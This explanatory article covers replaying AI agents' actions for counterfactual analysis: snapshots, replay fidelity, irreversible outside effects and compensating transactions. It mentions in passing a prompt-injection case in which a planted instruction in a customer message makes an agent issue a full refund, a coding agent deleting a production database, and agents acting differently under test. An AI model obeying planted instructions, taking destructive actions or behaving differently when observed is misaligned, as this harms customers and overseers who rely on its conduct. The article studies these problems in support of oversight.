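# Replaying AI agents' actions when outside services and other actors cannot be reset

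## Replaying an agent's action to learn what would have happened

An AI agent is a language model connected to a program, called the harness, that lets it act. The harness gives the model its instructions and a record of events so far. The model responds with a tool call, which may be a command to run, a database query or a request to an outside service. The harness executes the call, adds the result to the record and prompts the model again. Many agents only look up information, but others change the systems they use, and their mistakes do more harm. In *Agentic Data Environments*, Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compare a tax agent that estimates last quarter's revenue with one that also corrects the accounts and files the return. An error in the estimate gives the user a wrong figure, but an error in the filing overwrites earlier records and can bring a penalty. DAPLab, the Columbia University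 laboratory that produced the comparison, lists real cases, including a coding agent that deleted a company's production database with a single call.

After an agent acts, the person responsible for it (the overseer) may want to know whether another action would have turned out better. Replay is one way to find out. It means restoring an earlier state of the agent's environment and continuing from there, with the same action or a different one.

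For example, a customer writes to an online shop's customer-service agent to say that an item arrived damaged. The agent looks up the order, instructs a payment service to refund £80, records the refund in the shop's database and emails the customer to confirm. The overseer later asks what would have happened if the agent had first asked for a photo of the damaged item. The original branch is the events that followed the refund, and the alternative branch is the events that would have followed the photo request.

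### Replay in a fully restorable environment

Suppose for now that the whole shop is a simulation. The shop, the database, a pretend payment service and a pretend mailbox all run in one container, a sealed-off set of files and programs on a single machine. The overseer can then answer the question in four steps.

1. Between two tool calls, just before the refund, the experimenter takes a snapshot: a saved copy of the files, the memory of the running programs, the database and the agent's conversation up to that point.
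2. To reset, the experimenter discards the current state and puts the saved copy back. The refund and the confirmation email vanish.
3. To branch, the experimenter loads the same copy into two separate containers, so that nothing done in one affects the other.
4. In one container the refund goes ahead again. In the other the agent's next action is the photo request. The same agent carries on from each, choosing its own later steps, and the experimenter compares how the two end.

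The parts of a snapshot have to come from the same moment. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, a system for saving and restoring agents' sandboxes, explain that restoring only the files leaves a running program with file contents in memory that no longer exist on disk, and restoring only the program leaves it working on files that have since changed. The agent's conversation has to match too, so *SPROUT* (2026), a training method for software agents, pairs each saved filesystem with the conversation from that moment. An agent whose conversation still contained the line "refund issued" would act on a refund that had not happened in the restored shop.

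Whether to rewind the conversation depends on the purpose. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a runtime that lets agents undo their mistakes without rewinding the conversation, so that the agent remembers what failed. This is sensible for recovery, but it would spoil a counterfactual comparison, because the agent in the alternative branch would know something it could not have known at the time.

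The simplest way to restore an earlier state is to return to the very beginning. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) supplies scripts that reset its test websites in this way. A replay usually needs to start from the middle of a run, however. The experimenter can reach that point by loading a saved copy or by starting afresh and repeating every recorded action. Repeating the actions is slow. Dong and colleagues measured 14.2 seconds per restore for a baseline that copied files, restarted the agent and re-executed its earlier actions, compared with a mean of 1.86 milliseconds for their own system.

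Re-executing an agent's earlier steps may be slow, but it allows the rebuilt state to be checked against the original run. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) rebuilds the state before a chosen step this way and accepts the result only if every observation matches the original byte for byte. Its environment resembles the refund example. It simulates the back office of an online retailer, with orders, refunds, stock and an outbox, and keeps its entire state in one data structure. The benchmark shows a failed run to a second model, which replaces one action. The original agent then continues from there five times.

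Their most instructive choice is the control. For each repair they also restore the same state, execute the agent's *original* action again, and let the agent continue five times. The score is a difference:

repair effect = success rate after the replacement action − success rate after the original action

The subtraction matters because an agent given a second try sometimes succeeds unaided. Canale and Soulis kept only failures that looked systematic, where the agent had failed at least two of three fresh attempts. But when they picked a step at random and replayed the agent's own action, 27.7% of the continuations still succeeded. An overseer who compared the photo request only with the recorded outcome would credit the request with successes that would have happened without it.

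In one of their cases, which involves compensation for late deliveries, the agent's email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Most of the diagnosing models proposed a corrected email, and four or five of the five continuations then succeeded, compared with one of five with the original. One model instead changed the amount of the refund issued a step earlier. None of its five continuations succeeded, compared with three of five when the agent's own refund was issued again. Nobody could have established from the transcript alone that this change would make things worse.

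### Who relies on replay

Replay is most obviously useful for tracing failures. Usually, a person or a model reads the finished transcript and names the mistake. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) object that this cannot separate a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it. They want any claim that an agent failed because of something in its history to rest on a continuation that someone has actually run. Few studies do this. When they had two language-model coders review 41 papers on agent failure, one coder found one paper that restored a working intermediate state and let the same agent continue, and the other found three. In their survey, *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, Liu and Li (2026) likewise treat replay as the strongest available evidence of what a step contributed,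 above signs of progress and tracing which information fed into which decision.

An overseer can also use replay to check what an agent says about itself. If the refund agent reports that a photo would have made no difference, the overseer can replay the run with the photo request and see whether the outcome changes. Replay can also test overseers. Canale and Soulis had supervisor models watch runs live and replace one action before it took effect, without knowing whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45.2 points when it diagnosed failures afterwards, but by only 30.6 points when it supervised the same runs live. At least for that model, skill at explaining failures is weak evidence of skill at preventing them.

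Others use replay mainly to find good actions. In tree search, an agent tries an action, looks at the result, backs up and tries another. Guo and colleagues let a game-playing agent return to earlier snapshots, and in a Mario game it scored 15 times as high as it did without them. Training uses the same technique. *SPROUT* waits until every attempt at a task has failed, then has the model choose points in those attempts to branch from. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) takes a step in a software agent's run, samples a different action there and continues, which yields a training signal for single steps as well as for whole runs.

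These uses need many branches, which existing tools cannot always support. *BranchBench* (2026) simulates agents that fork a database, change it and compare the results. Ang and colleagues report that none of the five database systems they tested completed the benchmark. In a search of 1,000 steps, one system got through 3% before it hit its limit on simultaneous branches. Restoring state that the experimenter fully controls is therefore possible in principle, but it sometimes takes a lot of computing resources.

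### One past case and the average over many

A shop deciding on a policy wants to know whether requesting photos saves money across all its claims, while the overseer in the example wants to know whether it would have saved money on one claim. The two questions can have opposite answers. Suppose that requesting photos deters enough false claims to save the shop £5 per claim on average. This customer may still have been honest, in which case the request would have saved nothing and made her wait an extra week.

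Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, a blog on causal inference from UCLA, gives the single-case quantity a formula:

ICE(u) = Y(1, u) − Y(0, u)

Here *u* is the individual case, Y(1, u) is the outcome if the agent requests a photo, and Y(0, u) is the outcome if it pays at once. The average effect is the mean difference between these two outcomes over many cases. *3 layer causal hierarchy*, a note on causal reasoning, places "What if I do X?" at the level of intervention and "What if I had acted differently?" at the level of counterfactuals.

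In ordinary life no one observes both terms of the formula for the same case. Van Buuren, in *Problem of causal inference*, gives the example of a patient who receives the standard treatment and lives four more years. Nobody sees that she would have died after one year if she had had the new surgery instead. This difficulty is called the fundamental problem of causal inference, a name he traces to Donald Rubin and to Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*. Randomised trials avoid the problem by estimating the average effect instead of each individual's. We could calculate the average if we knew every individual effect, but we cannot recover the individual effects from the average.

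In a deterministic simulation, replay almost entirely avoids the problem, because the experimenter can run both actions from the same state. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) uses a physics environment in which the same actions and random seed reproduce a run bit for bit, so two branches differ only in the change the experimenter made.

Language-model agents choose their words partly at random, so replaying the same step can give different results. *RippleCP* (2026), which compares pairs of branches in coding agents, found that the favoured branch can change when a pair is run again, so it repeats the unstable pairs. With enough repeats, the overseer learns how this claim would *probably* have gone after a photo request. This is still an average over the agent's random choices, with the case held fixed. It is much closer to the overseer's question than an average over all customers,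 but it does not show how this one run would have ended.

*CG-World* (2026), a dataset for training models of how environments change, labels interventions and strict counterfactuals separately. A branch with a changed action counts as an intervention. It counts as a strict counterfactual only if it also starts from a fully recorded run and keeps that run's background conditions fixed. An experimenter loses control of those conditions once the agent deals with anyone outside the container.

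### What a reset leaves untouched

If the shop is real, the agent still runs in a container and the shop still keeps its own database, but a real payment service has moved the money and a real customer has read the email. The experimenter then resets the container to the moment before the refund.

| State | Who holds it | After the reset |
|---|---|---|
| Files in the container | The shop | As they were before the refund |
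| The agent's conversation | The shop | Ends before the refund |
| The local database | The shop | Shows no refund |
| The bank's ledger | The bank | Still shows £80 paid |
| The customer's inbox | The mail provider | Still holds the confirmation |
| The customer's memory | The customer | She still knows she has her money |

A reset restores the inside state listed in the first three rows, but not the outside state in the last three, because someone else holds it. Better snapshots do not change this. Guo and colleagues compared four sandbox systems that save and restore files and running programs, and none covered the state of remote services.

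The restored container no longer reflects what has happened outside it. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case. An agent buying one laptop for a school saves a checkpoint, obtains approval for a single purchase and authorises payment to one supplier. It then restores the checkpoint to look at another supplier. If the system relies only on the restored workspace, it may request the same approval again, or go ahead with the second supplier even though payment to the first is still authorised. In the refund example, the agent could likewise pay the customer another £80.

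An agent's action is hard to replay when it involves outside services and other actors, because the experimenter cannot read all of their state, cannot reset it, and cannot stop them from reacting to what the replay sends.

An experimenter cannot read a service's full state because the service shows outsiders only what its interface returns. A payment service may report that a refund is complete without revealing the fraud score it attached to the customer. Ang and colleagues describe how a single web request can trigger business logic on a server, which starts background jobs, calls other services, writes files and changes a database. The agent that sent the request sees only one reply. Without access to the rest, the experimenter cannot save the service's state or even check whether two runs began from the same state.

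Resetting an outside service to an earlier state requires its owner's cooperation, which most services don't offer. Ang and colleagues conclude that experimenters will have to use approximations unless outside services provide versioned interfaces. Even those interfaces could not reset people, such as a customer who remembers an email.

Even if the bank and the customer had stayed as they were, a replay that contacts them would change them. If the agent asks the customer for a photo after the reset, she already has her £80, and she may ignore the request or write back to ask what is going on. Neither response is good evidence of what she would have done while still waiting for her money. Repeating the replay makes this worse. Canale and Soulis ran five continuations from the same snapshot to average out the agent's randomness. Doing that here would send the customer five photo requests, and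 only the first would reach her before she had received any others.

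## What a replay must match before its result counts as evidence

The overseer wants to attribute the difference between the two branches to asking for a photo. That conclusion depends on five premises.

1. The restored inside state is complete. The files, running programs, database and conversation are as they were before the refund, and so are less visible things, such as the position of random-number streams.
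2. The first run left nothing behind outside. The customer does not have the £80 or the confirmation email.
3. Services answer the alternative action as the real ones would. If the agent sees the photo and issues a half refund, the payment service accepts or rejects it as the real service would have.
4. People and other agents respond as they would have. The customer sends a photo, complains or gives up, just as she would have done while still waiting for her money.
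5. The agent behaves as it would in the real situation, and does not act differently because something looks like a test.

If all five premises hold, the branches share everything up to the refund, and afterwards they differ only because of the agent's action and chance. When chance is held fixed or averaged out, the difference between their outcomes is the effect of the action. If a premise fails, that difference also includes the effect of something else. Premise 2 fails because the customer already has her £80, and premise 4 fails because she sends a puzzled reply.

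Researchers who build replay tools state similar conditions. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) present a system that replays the recorded history of several cooperating agents up to a chosen point. They guarantee that history only if the software behaves deterministically given the recorded responses, and only if the relevant outside state has returned to its starting point or stayed isolated. They therefore assume premise 2. Liu and Li say that hidden state, irreversible operations and changing services limit the precision of replay.

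Later sections test premises 2 to 5. Premise 1 concerns only what the experimenter controls, but a restored state can pass several sensible checks and still be incomplete.

### Exact and distributional replay

How closely a replay has to match the original depends on the question being asked. An exact replay reproduces the original run step for step when nothing is changed. In a distributional replay, individual runs may differ from the original, but over many runs each outcome occurs as often as it would in the original situation.

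Suppose a payment service fails on one call in ten. If one call in ten also fails in the replay, but the failures fall on different calls, the replay is not exact but can still be distributional. If no call ever fails in the replay, it is neither exact nor distributional.

Answering a question about one past case, with its chance events held fixed, requires exact replay. If the payment service happened to time out during the original run, the alternative branch should get the same timeout when it makes the same call. Otherwise the photo request might look better only because the second run avoided the timeout. Estimating how this claim would *usually* have gone after a photo request requires only distributional replay, but it requires several continuations in each branch.

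Pakhomov and Nijkamp test for exact replay with a fixed policy that always makes the same choice in the same situation. Language models often don't do this. When they sent identical requests, with the same random seed, to a model hosted by another company, none of the four calls they could compare returned the same output, whereas all 34 calls did on a server they controlled.

Setting a model's temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most likely next word, does not reliably make a replay repeat the original actions. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) restarted software-engineering runs from the middle at temperature zero and let the same model continue. A small model stored in one compressed number format departed from its original actions in more than 90% of continuations, and a larger model in another format did so in about half. An overseer whose agent runs on someone else's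 servers may therefore have to settle for estimating how often each outcome occurs across many replays.

### Identical snapshots that replayed differently

Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested premise 1 directly, in a simulated environment where an agent fills hidden slots in a grid by calling tools. Instead of a language model, they used a fixed program that knew the right answers and retried failed calls up to ten times per slot, so any difference between runs had to come from the environment.

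With random tool failures switched off, the snapshots looked sound. The researchers restored five copies of each of 108 distinct states and compared their hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the data. For every state, all five hashes matched. When the researchers altered a single field in a snapshot, the check caught the change all 45 times.

They then made each tool call fail at random, with a probability of 5% or 20%, and continued from 24 states at each rate. The table gives the number of states, out of 24, in which the continuations differed.

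| Comparison | 5% failure rate | 20% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two fresh runs with the same seed | 0 | 0 |
| Original run and a state rebuilt by repeating its actions | 0 | 0 |
| Original run and a restored snapshot | 9 | 20 |
| Five restored copies, compared with one another | 0 | 0 |
| Original run and a snapshot restored with its random stream | 0 | 0 |

The cause was that the snapshot saved the grid, the messages and the counters, but not the random number generator's position in its sequence. A seed fixes that sequence, and each draw takes the next number from it. The original run had already used part of the sequence by the time of the snapshot, but the restored process received only the seed and started from the beginning. A call that failed in the original could therefore succeed in the replay.

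Matching the random seed but not the position in the random sequence barely reduced divergence. Pakhomov and Nijkamp calculated that two unrelated random sequences would have made 45% of the states diverge at the lower failure rate and 84% at the higher one. The observed figures were 38% and 83%. Fewer states diverged at the lower rate mainly because there were fewer failures to reproduce. When each call has a 5% chance of failing, a continuation of about seven calls has no failures about 70% of the time.

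The five copies all started from the same wrong position, so they agreed perfectly with one another but often disagreed with the run they were supposed to reproduce. Their agreement is the most troubling result, because an experimenter who restores a snapshot several times and sees identical behavior might reasonably conclude that the restore works. Only a comparison with a separate reference exposed the fault. That reference can be the original continuation or a state rebuilt by repeating the recorded actions.

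Pakhomov and Nijkamp fixed this by saving the position of the random stream with each snapshot and restoring it before continuing, after which every divergence from the original disappeared. They note that this does not prove the state was complete, since it could still be missing something their test program never touched.

The final grade did not differ in any of the 24 states, under any condition, because the program kept retrying until it succeeded, so comparing only final grades would have missed the problem entirely. The experiment did not measure whether the differences hidden by the grade would change what a language model does. They probably sometimes would, because a model that sees a call fail may change its plan, whereas this program tried again.

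Besides random streams, a restore can miss what running programs hold in memory. In AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied saved database files back into place, but the running program kept using the version in its memory. The program raised no error, and they noticed only because they compared fingerprints of the state afterwards. Dong and colleagues point out that the coding agents SWE-agent and OpenHands reset their workspaces with Git, which restores files but not running programs.

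### Reporting how well a replay agrees

Pakhomov and Nijkamp conclude that researchers should measure whether a restore works and publish the result, which they call a replay certificate. The certificate is the rate at which restored runs agree with a reference run when a fixed test policy acts in both and nobody has edited the history. The experimenter chooses the required rate in advance. For a question about the distribution of outcomes, the experimenter instead shows that outcomes in restored and original runs differ by no more than a margin chosen in advance. Pakhomov and Nijkamp reviewed earlier methods and found none published with the certificate its question required.

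Gonuguntla repeated 11,702 recorded actions to rebuild 708 branches, and 99.99% of the return codes matched. *Trace2Eval* (2026) rebuilds working environments from records of real coding sessions and scores each environment by how closely its tool results agree with the recorded ones. The mean score over 132 environments was 0.9175, and 13 scored below 0.8.

These rates are hard to compare because they measure agreement on different things. A return code shows whether a command succeeded, but two successful commands can print different text. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, show how much the choice of what to compare matters. They re-executed the recorded code from 71 failed AppWorld runs, twice under each of two procedures. One used the declared settings, and the other also reset the random-number generator before every recorded step. The table shows how many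 runs counted as reproduced.

| What had to match the original | Declared settings | Generator also reset before each step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and verdict | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 | 70 |
| Verdict only | 70 | 70 |

Under the declared settings, the same replays were 59% or 99% successful, depending on what was compared. Most of the gap came from printed messages about when login tokens expired, which did not affect the final database. In four cases, however, the printed output and the verdict matched but the database contained different rows.

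Even the strictest comparison missed a difference that mattered. In one original run, the agent logged in 20 times and received the same access token each time. The replay under the declared settings received 20 different tokens, but the two runs looked alike because the program printed only the first. Liu and Lu then added a short program that logged out with the latest token and tried to use the first. In the replay with the generator reset, which had a single token as in the original, the logout cancelled that token and the app refused the request. In the replay with 20 tokens, the first still worked, and the program changed a playlist.

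That replay matched the original on every recorded action that Liu and Lu compared but responded differently to a new action. This matters for counterfactual questions because the alternative branch consists of new actions.

### Changing one step and running on

Two recent methods use replay to find the step responsible for a failure, and both rely on assumptions about the environment.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) begins with a case close to the refund example. A customer's message contains a planted instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund, and the agent obeys. The refund call does the harm, but the agent had decided on the refund one step earlier. To locate that decision, Shah's tool keeps all the earlier actions as recorded, resamples the agent's choice at one step from the same model and lets the agent continue to the end. After many repetitions, it reports how often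 the run ends badly, with a confidence interval. The experimenter can also force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the conversation or switch to another model from that step onwards. Replacing the refund with a photo request would be a forced action.

Redrawing an early step also makes the agent redo all its later choices. An irrelevant early step can then seem important because redrawing it gives the agent another chance at the step that mattered. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which a redraw still clearly changes the outcome, after which the run is committed.

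Some failures need two mistakes. Suppose that a run ends badly only if two steps both go wrong, and that each goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. Redrawing both lowers the chance of failure from 1 to 0.09, so together the two recorded mistakes account for 0.91. Redrawing one while the other stays wrong lowers the chance from 1 to 0.3, an effect of 0.7. Adding that effect for both steps gives 1.4, which is more than the whole. Shah uses the Shapley value, a rule for sharing credit, which averages a step's effect over the case where the other step is still wrong (0.7) and the case where it has already been redrawn (0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21):

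(0.7 + 0.21) / 2 = 0.455

In a synthetic test with a total effect of 0.91, Shah's estimates for the two steps were 0.44 and 0.45.

All of this requires an environment that the experimenter can run repeatedly from the same state. Shah's demonstrations use mocks, stand-ins that return prepared responses to expected calls, and Shah treats real tools with side effects as out of scope.

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) looks for a correction instead of sampling the agent's own choice again. For each step of a failed run, a language model proposes three small edits. The method applies each edit, recomputes the later steps and checks whether the task now succeeds. A step counts as responsible for the failure if any of its edits makes the task succeed, and the smallest successful edit becomes the repair. The paper reports repairs for 555 of 1,299 failed runs across four benchmarks.

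The meaning of "recomputes" varies between the benchmarks. For programming tasks, the method runs the corrected code against tests in a container. For mathematics, web search and medical browsing, it has no comparable way to run the correction, so a language model judges whether the edited run would have succeeded, which makes the alternative branch partly a prediction. When Bonagiri and colleagues checked 30 repairs by hand on each of the two browsing benchmarks, they confirmed 90.9% and 86.2% of those they could decide. This is a respectable result for judging whether an answer is correct, but the check did not test whether a live website would have returned the pages that the edited run relied on.

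A rule that accepts any success among three attempts can also be met by luck. Canale and Soulis measured a 27.7% success rate when agents merely repeated their own action. At that rate, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed 62% of the time. Luan and colleagues found similar instability in groups of agents running at temperature zero. When they reran a failed task from the start, the same failure recurred only 67.97% of the time. Their controlled replay raised this to 80.78%, so about one failure in five still did not recur.

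Having a model judge the finished transcript takes fewer resources than replaying the run. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced a benchmark for this. It defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed, but the judges never run the correction. They did better than random guessing, but Shah puts the best accuracy at identifying the step at about 14%.

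The labels are part of the problem. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, re-examined 29 of the benchmark's cases and considered the labelled answer uncertain in 14. Nine of those runs contained several separate attempts at the task, each with its own possible mistake. GPT-5 named the labelled step in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones. Ma and colleagues instead treat a judge's answer as a hypothesis to test. They edit the suspected instruction or plan, continue from there and see whether the run improves. This confirmed or refuted between 30% and 60% of the hypotheses and left the rest unsettled.

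Labels can also reward a judge for always naming the same step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examines customer-service failures in which most agents left something undone rather than taking a decisive wrong action. In such cases the labelling rule marks the point where the agent gave up, which is usually near the end, so a judge that always names the last step scores well. Canale and Soulis tested this strategy by replay. When they forced GPT-6.1 Sol to change the last step, its repairs raised the success rate by 28.1 points, compared with 45.2 when it could choose the step. Their ranking of models also depended on how they scored them. GPT-6 Astra came first for agreeing with other models about which step was at fault, but eighth for repairing the runs.

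Transcript judges do have the advantage that reading a transcript sends no requests to anyone. Replay gives better evidence only when the experimenter can run the alternative without breaking the premises.

### Error that differs between the branches

In practice, some premises will fail at least slightly. A stand-in (anything that answers in place of a real service or person during a test) will not behave exactly like the original. The validity of the comparison depends more on how this error differs between the two branches than on its size.

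Let V(a) be the true value of action *a*, such as the share of runs that would end well if the agent took that action in the real situation. Let b(a) be the amount by which the stand-in misstates it. The replay then measures

M(a) = V(a) + b(a)

Subtracting the measurement for action A from the measurement for action B gives

M(B) − M(A) = [V(B) − V(A)] + [b(B) − b(A)]

The first bracket is what the overseer wants to know. The second is the error in the comparison.

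Suppose A is paying the claim at once and B is asking for a photo, and a simulated customer is more likely than real customers to abandon the claim after a photo request.

| | True success rate | Measured success rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: pay at once | 0.60 | 0.62 | +0.02 |
| B: ask for a photo | 0.70 | 0.55 | −0.15 |
| B minus A | +0.10 | −0.07 | −0.17 |

Asking for a photo is actually better by 10 points, but the replay makes it look worse by 7. The sign flips because the difference between the two errors is larger than the true difference and has the opposite sign.

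Error cancels only when it is equal in both branches. If the simulated customer had lowered both success rates by 0.15, to 0.45 and 0.55, the difference would still have been 0.10. A copied website on which every agent scores too low can therefore still rank two actions correctly if it lowers both scores equally. A recording of the original run is likely to fit A better than B, so its error probably won't cancel.

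The control used by Canale and Soulis also works for this reason. Spontaneous recovery and the effects of restarting occur in both sets of continuations, so subtracting one result from the other cancels them out. When both sets began with the agent's own action, the measured effect was only −0.6 points. The subtraction cannot remove an error that occurs only with the alternative action, such as a simulated customer's unrealistic reaction to a photo request.

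More repetitions would not remove b(B) − b(A) either, because they reduce only the error due to chance. With 1,000 runs of each action, the 95% confidence interval for the measured difference in the example would run from about −0.11 to −0.03, and the overseer would be confident but wrong that asking for a photo made things worse.

The overseer can check only one of the two errors against the case itself. Action A happened, so its replay can be compared with the record, and the measured agreement rate gives some idea of b(A). Action B did not happen, so there is no record to compare its replay with. Liu and Lu's run with 20 logins shows how much the two errors can differ. The replay matched the record on everything they compared, then accepted a request that should have been refused.

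## Effects that cannot be taken back

Premise 2 requires the first run to leave nothing behind outside the container. In the refund example, the run left an £80 payment and a confirmation email. An experimenter who cannot reset the bank or the mail provider might try to clean up by hand, charging the customer's card £80 again and recalling the email, before letting the restored agent ask for the photo. Whether this gives the alternative branch a fair start depends on what each clean-up step restores and what it leaves behind.

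An effect is irreversible when no available action can restore the outside state to what it was. Which actions are available depends on who is acting. A bank's engineers may be able to delete an entry from its ledger, but a shop that uses the bank cannot. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for restoring a state exactly. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever wants to undo the change must already have the authority to write that state back without anyone else's help. Outsiders must not have seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime.

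An effect then falls into one of four cases.

- Restored exactly: all three requirements hold. An agent changes the title of an unpublished product listing and changes it back before anyone opens it.
- Compensated: a second action offsets the first without erasing that it happened. The shop charges a customer twice and refunds one of the charges.
- Hidden but remembered: the visible trace is gone, but a person or a log still has the information. The shop deletes a mistaken public notice that forty customers have read.
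- Beyond any remedy: nothing restores, offsets or hides the effect. An agent erases the only copy of a customer's photographs.

Six effects that agents can easily cause show where the definition is clear and where it needs care.

| Effect | Usual remedy | What remains afterwards | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A charge | A refund | Two ledger entries, perhaps a fee | Compensated |
| An email | Recalling it | The reader's knowledge of it | Hidden but remembered |
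| A deleted account | Reopening it | Depends on what the provider kept | Any of the four |
| A used one-time code | Requesting a new code | The old code stays spent | Compensated |
| A consumed rate limit | Waiting | The replay happens later | Irreversible until the limit renews |
| A disclosed secret | Deleting the message | Outsiders know the secret | Beyond any remedy |

The email belongs in its row only if the recipient has read it. If the mail server removes it before then and the recipient sees no notice of the recall, the shop has almost exactly restored the earlier state. How fully the account can be restored depends on whether the provider still has its data. A provider that keeps deleted data for a month may be able to reopen the account unchanged within that time. If the provider has erased the data, the owner can open a new account under the same name, but without the old one's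 history.

A one-time code causes a problem when the snapshot is taken after the agent receives the code but before it uses it. The original run uses up the code. The restored agent still has the code and no record of using it, so it submits the code again and the service rejects it. The alternative branch then fails at a step that would have succeeded if the agent had taken that branch the first time.

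A rate limit caps how many requests a service accepts from one client in a given period. Suppose the cap is 100 requests an hour and the original run sent 70 after the snapshot. An alternative branch that starts immediately has 30 left, and if it needs 50, it will fail for a reason unrelated to the action under test. The only way to get the 70 requests back is to wait an hour, but by then stock, prices or opening hours may have changed.

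Disclosure is the hardest effect to repair. Waghmare and Sufi classify the intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even when the sender can delete the stored message, because a backup cannot erase what the readers have learned. Changing a leaked password compensates for the disclosure by making the leaked copy useless, but there is no equivalent for a leaked medical record.

### Real actions and the output commit problem

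Database researchers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Gray's *The Transaction Concept* (1981) describes a transaction as a group of changes that either commits, so that all of them persist, or aborts, so that none do. To allow aborts, the system logs the old values and restores them if necessary. Gray recognized that this works only for some actions. The system does not need to undo "unprotected" actions, such as writing to a temporary file. It can and must undo "protected" actions, such as changing a database record, if the transaction aborts. It cannot undo "real" actions, such as dispensing cash.

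Gray compares the log to the string that Theseus unwound in the Labyrinth. Theseus undid his entry by following the string back, but the Minotaur stayed dead. In an interview with the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, Gray also said that one can only "compensate" for drilling a hole in metal or firing a missile.

Gray's solution was to log real actions and postpone performing them until the transaction commits. An experimenter who holds back an agent's final request relies on the same idea. Postponement doesn't help once the machine has paid out the money. Gray also discussed databases that keep every past value, so that a user can look up the state of the accounts at the end of the year. He found it unclear how such a database should represent an operation on a real device, such as a payout, as another version. A snapshot of the shop's container also leaves unclear how to represent such an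 operation.

*A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, considers crashes among programs that exchange messages and occasionally save their states. If one program crashes and returns to a state from before it sent a message, the program that received the message has to go back too. Otherwise, the combined state would include the receipt of a message that was never sent, which no correct run could produce. The second program's return can then force a third to go back, and so on, sometimes all the way to the beginning.

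Rollback cannot extend to the outside world, because a printer cannot unprint a character and a cash machine cannot recover the notes it has dispensed. Before a system sends any output, it must therefore make sure that it can always recover the state from which the output is sent. Elnozahy and colleagues call this the output commit problem. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which studies what happens when AI agents restart from a snapshot, cites Strom and Yemini's *Optimistic Recovery in Distributed Systems* (1985) as an early source for the problem.

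After the reset in the refund example, the bank has received a refund instruction that the restored agent has never sent. Under the survey's definition, no correct run could produce this combination. The alternative branch therefore starts from a situation that could not have arisen if the agent had asked for a photo first.

In *Exploring Failure Transparency and the Limits of Generic Recovery*, Lowell, Chandra and Chen (2000) call a recovery consistent if everything the user saw, before and after the crash, could have come from a single run without a crash. In their example, a program flips a coin, displays "heads", crashes, returns to a state from before the flip, flips again and displays "tails". Either result would have been correct, but no uninterrupted run displays both. The remedy is to save the outcome of each chance event before showing the user anything that depends on it, so that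 the recovered program stays consistent with what it has already shown.

An experimenter cannot use this remedy, because it forces the recovered program to repeat its original choice, and a counterfactual replay has to make a different one. An experimenter who runs the replay against the real bank and the real customer is deliberately displaying tails after heads, because the shop pays and then asks for a photo as if it had not paid.

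Lowell and colleagues also allow a recovered program to repeat outputs it has already produced, because duplicates are very hard to rule out and users can probably overlook them. This is reasonable for a line of text shown twice on a screen but not for a refund issued twice, and even a second confirmation email might prompt the customer to write in.

### Why compensation is not a fresh start

Gray explains that once a transaction has committed, only a further transaction can alter its effects. If an employer underpays someone, the correction is another payment. He calls this a compensating transaction and relates it to an old bookkeeping rule. An accountant who finds an error notes it and adds an offsetting entry instead of altering the books, so they remain a complete history of the business.

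Gray's longer example is a travel agent who books flights, a car and hotel rooms for a customer who then cancels the trip. The agent can only cancel the bookings one by one, because each was a finished transaction with a separate company and cannot be aborted. Gray proposes that every step record a compensating transaction to use if the whole trip falls through. As a last resort, he suggests, the compensation might be to send the message "Help, I can't handle this" to a human.

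In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) turned this into a general design. A long transaction ties up parts of a database and delays shorter ones. They split it into a sequence of smaller transactions, called a saga, and let other users' transactions run in between. The database guarantees that either the whole sequence completes or compensating transactions amend the part that ran. Other users can see and act on the intermediate results before the compensating transactions run.

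A business can usually live with this. It wants the balance to be right, the room to be free again and nobody to be owed anything. An experimenter wants something stricter, which a little notation makes clear. Let *s* be the outside state before the agent acts, *a* the agent's action and *c* the compensation, so that c(a(s)) is the outside state after both. The business needs c(a(s)) to be about as good as *s*. The experimenter needs

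response to *x* from c(a(s)) = response to *x* from *s*

for every message *x* that the alternative branch might send. If outside parties respond partly at random, the two sides need to agree in how often each response occurs. Compensation is designed for the first goal. Because it adds to the history instead of removing anything, it fails the second whenever an outside party consults that history.

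Suppose the payment service holds any second refund on the same order for manual review. After the first run, the shop reverses the £80 refund by charging the customer again, which restores her balance. In the alternative branch, the agent asks for a photo, sees minor damage and offers a half refund of £40. The service finds the earlier refund on the order and holds the payment for a week. The overseer records that asking for a photo led to a half refund and a week's delay, although the delay was due entirely to the first run.

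Replaying the original action as a control, as Canale and Soulis did, would remove this delay from the comparison if the experimenter compensated after every run. A full refund would then also go to manual review, so the delay would appear in both branches. Other traces would not cancel out. For example, a customer whom the shop has refunded and then charged again may accept a second refund without comment but respond angrily to a request for a photo.

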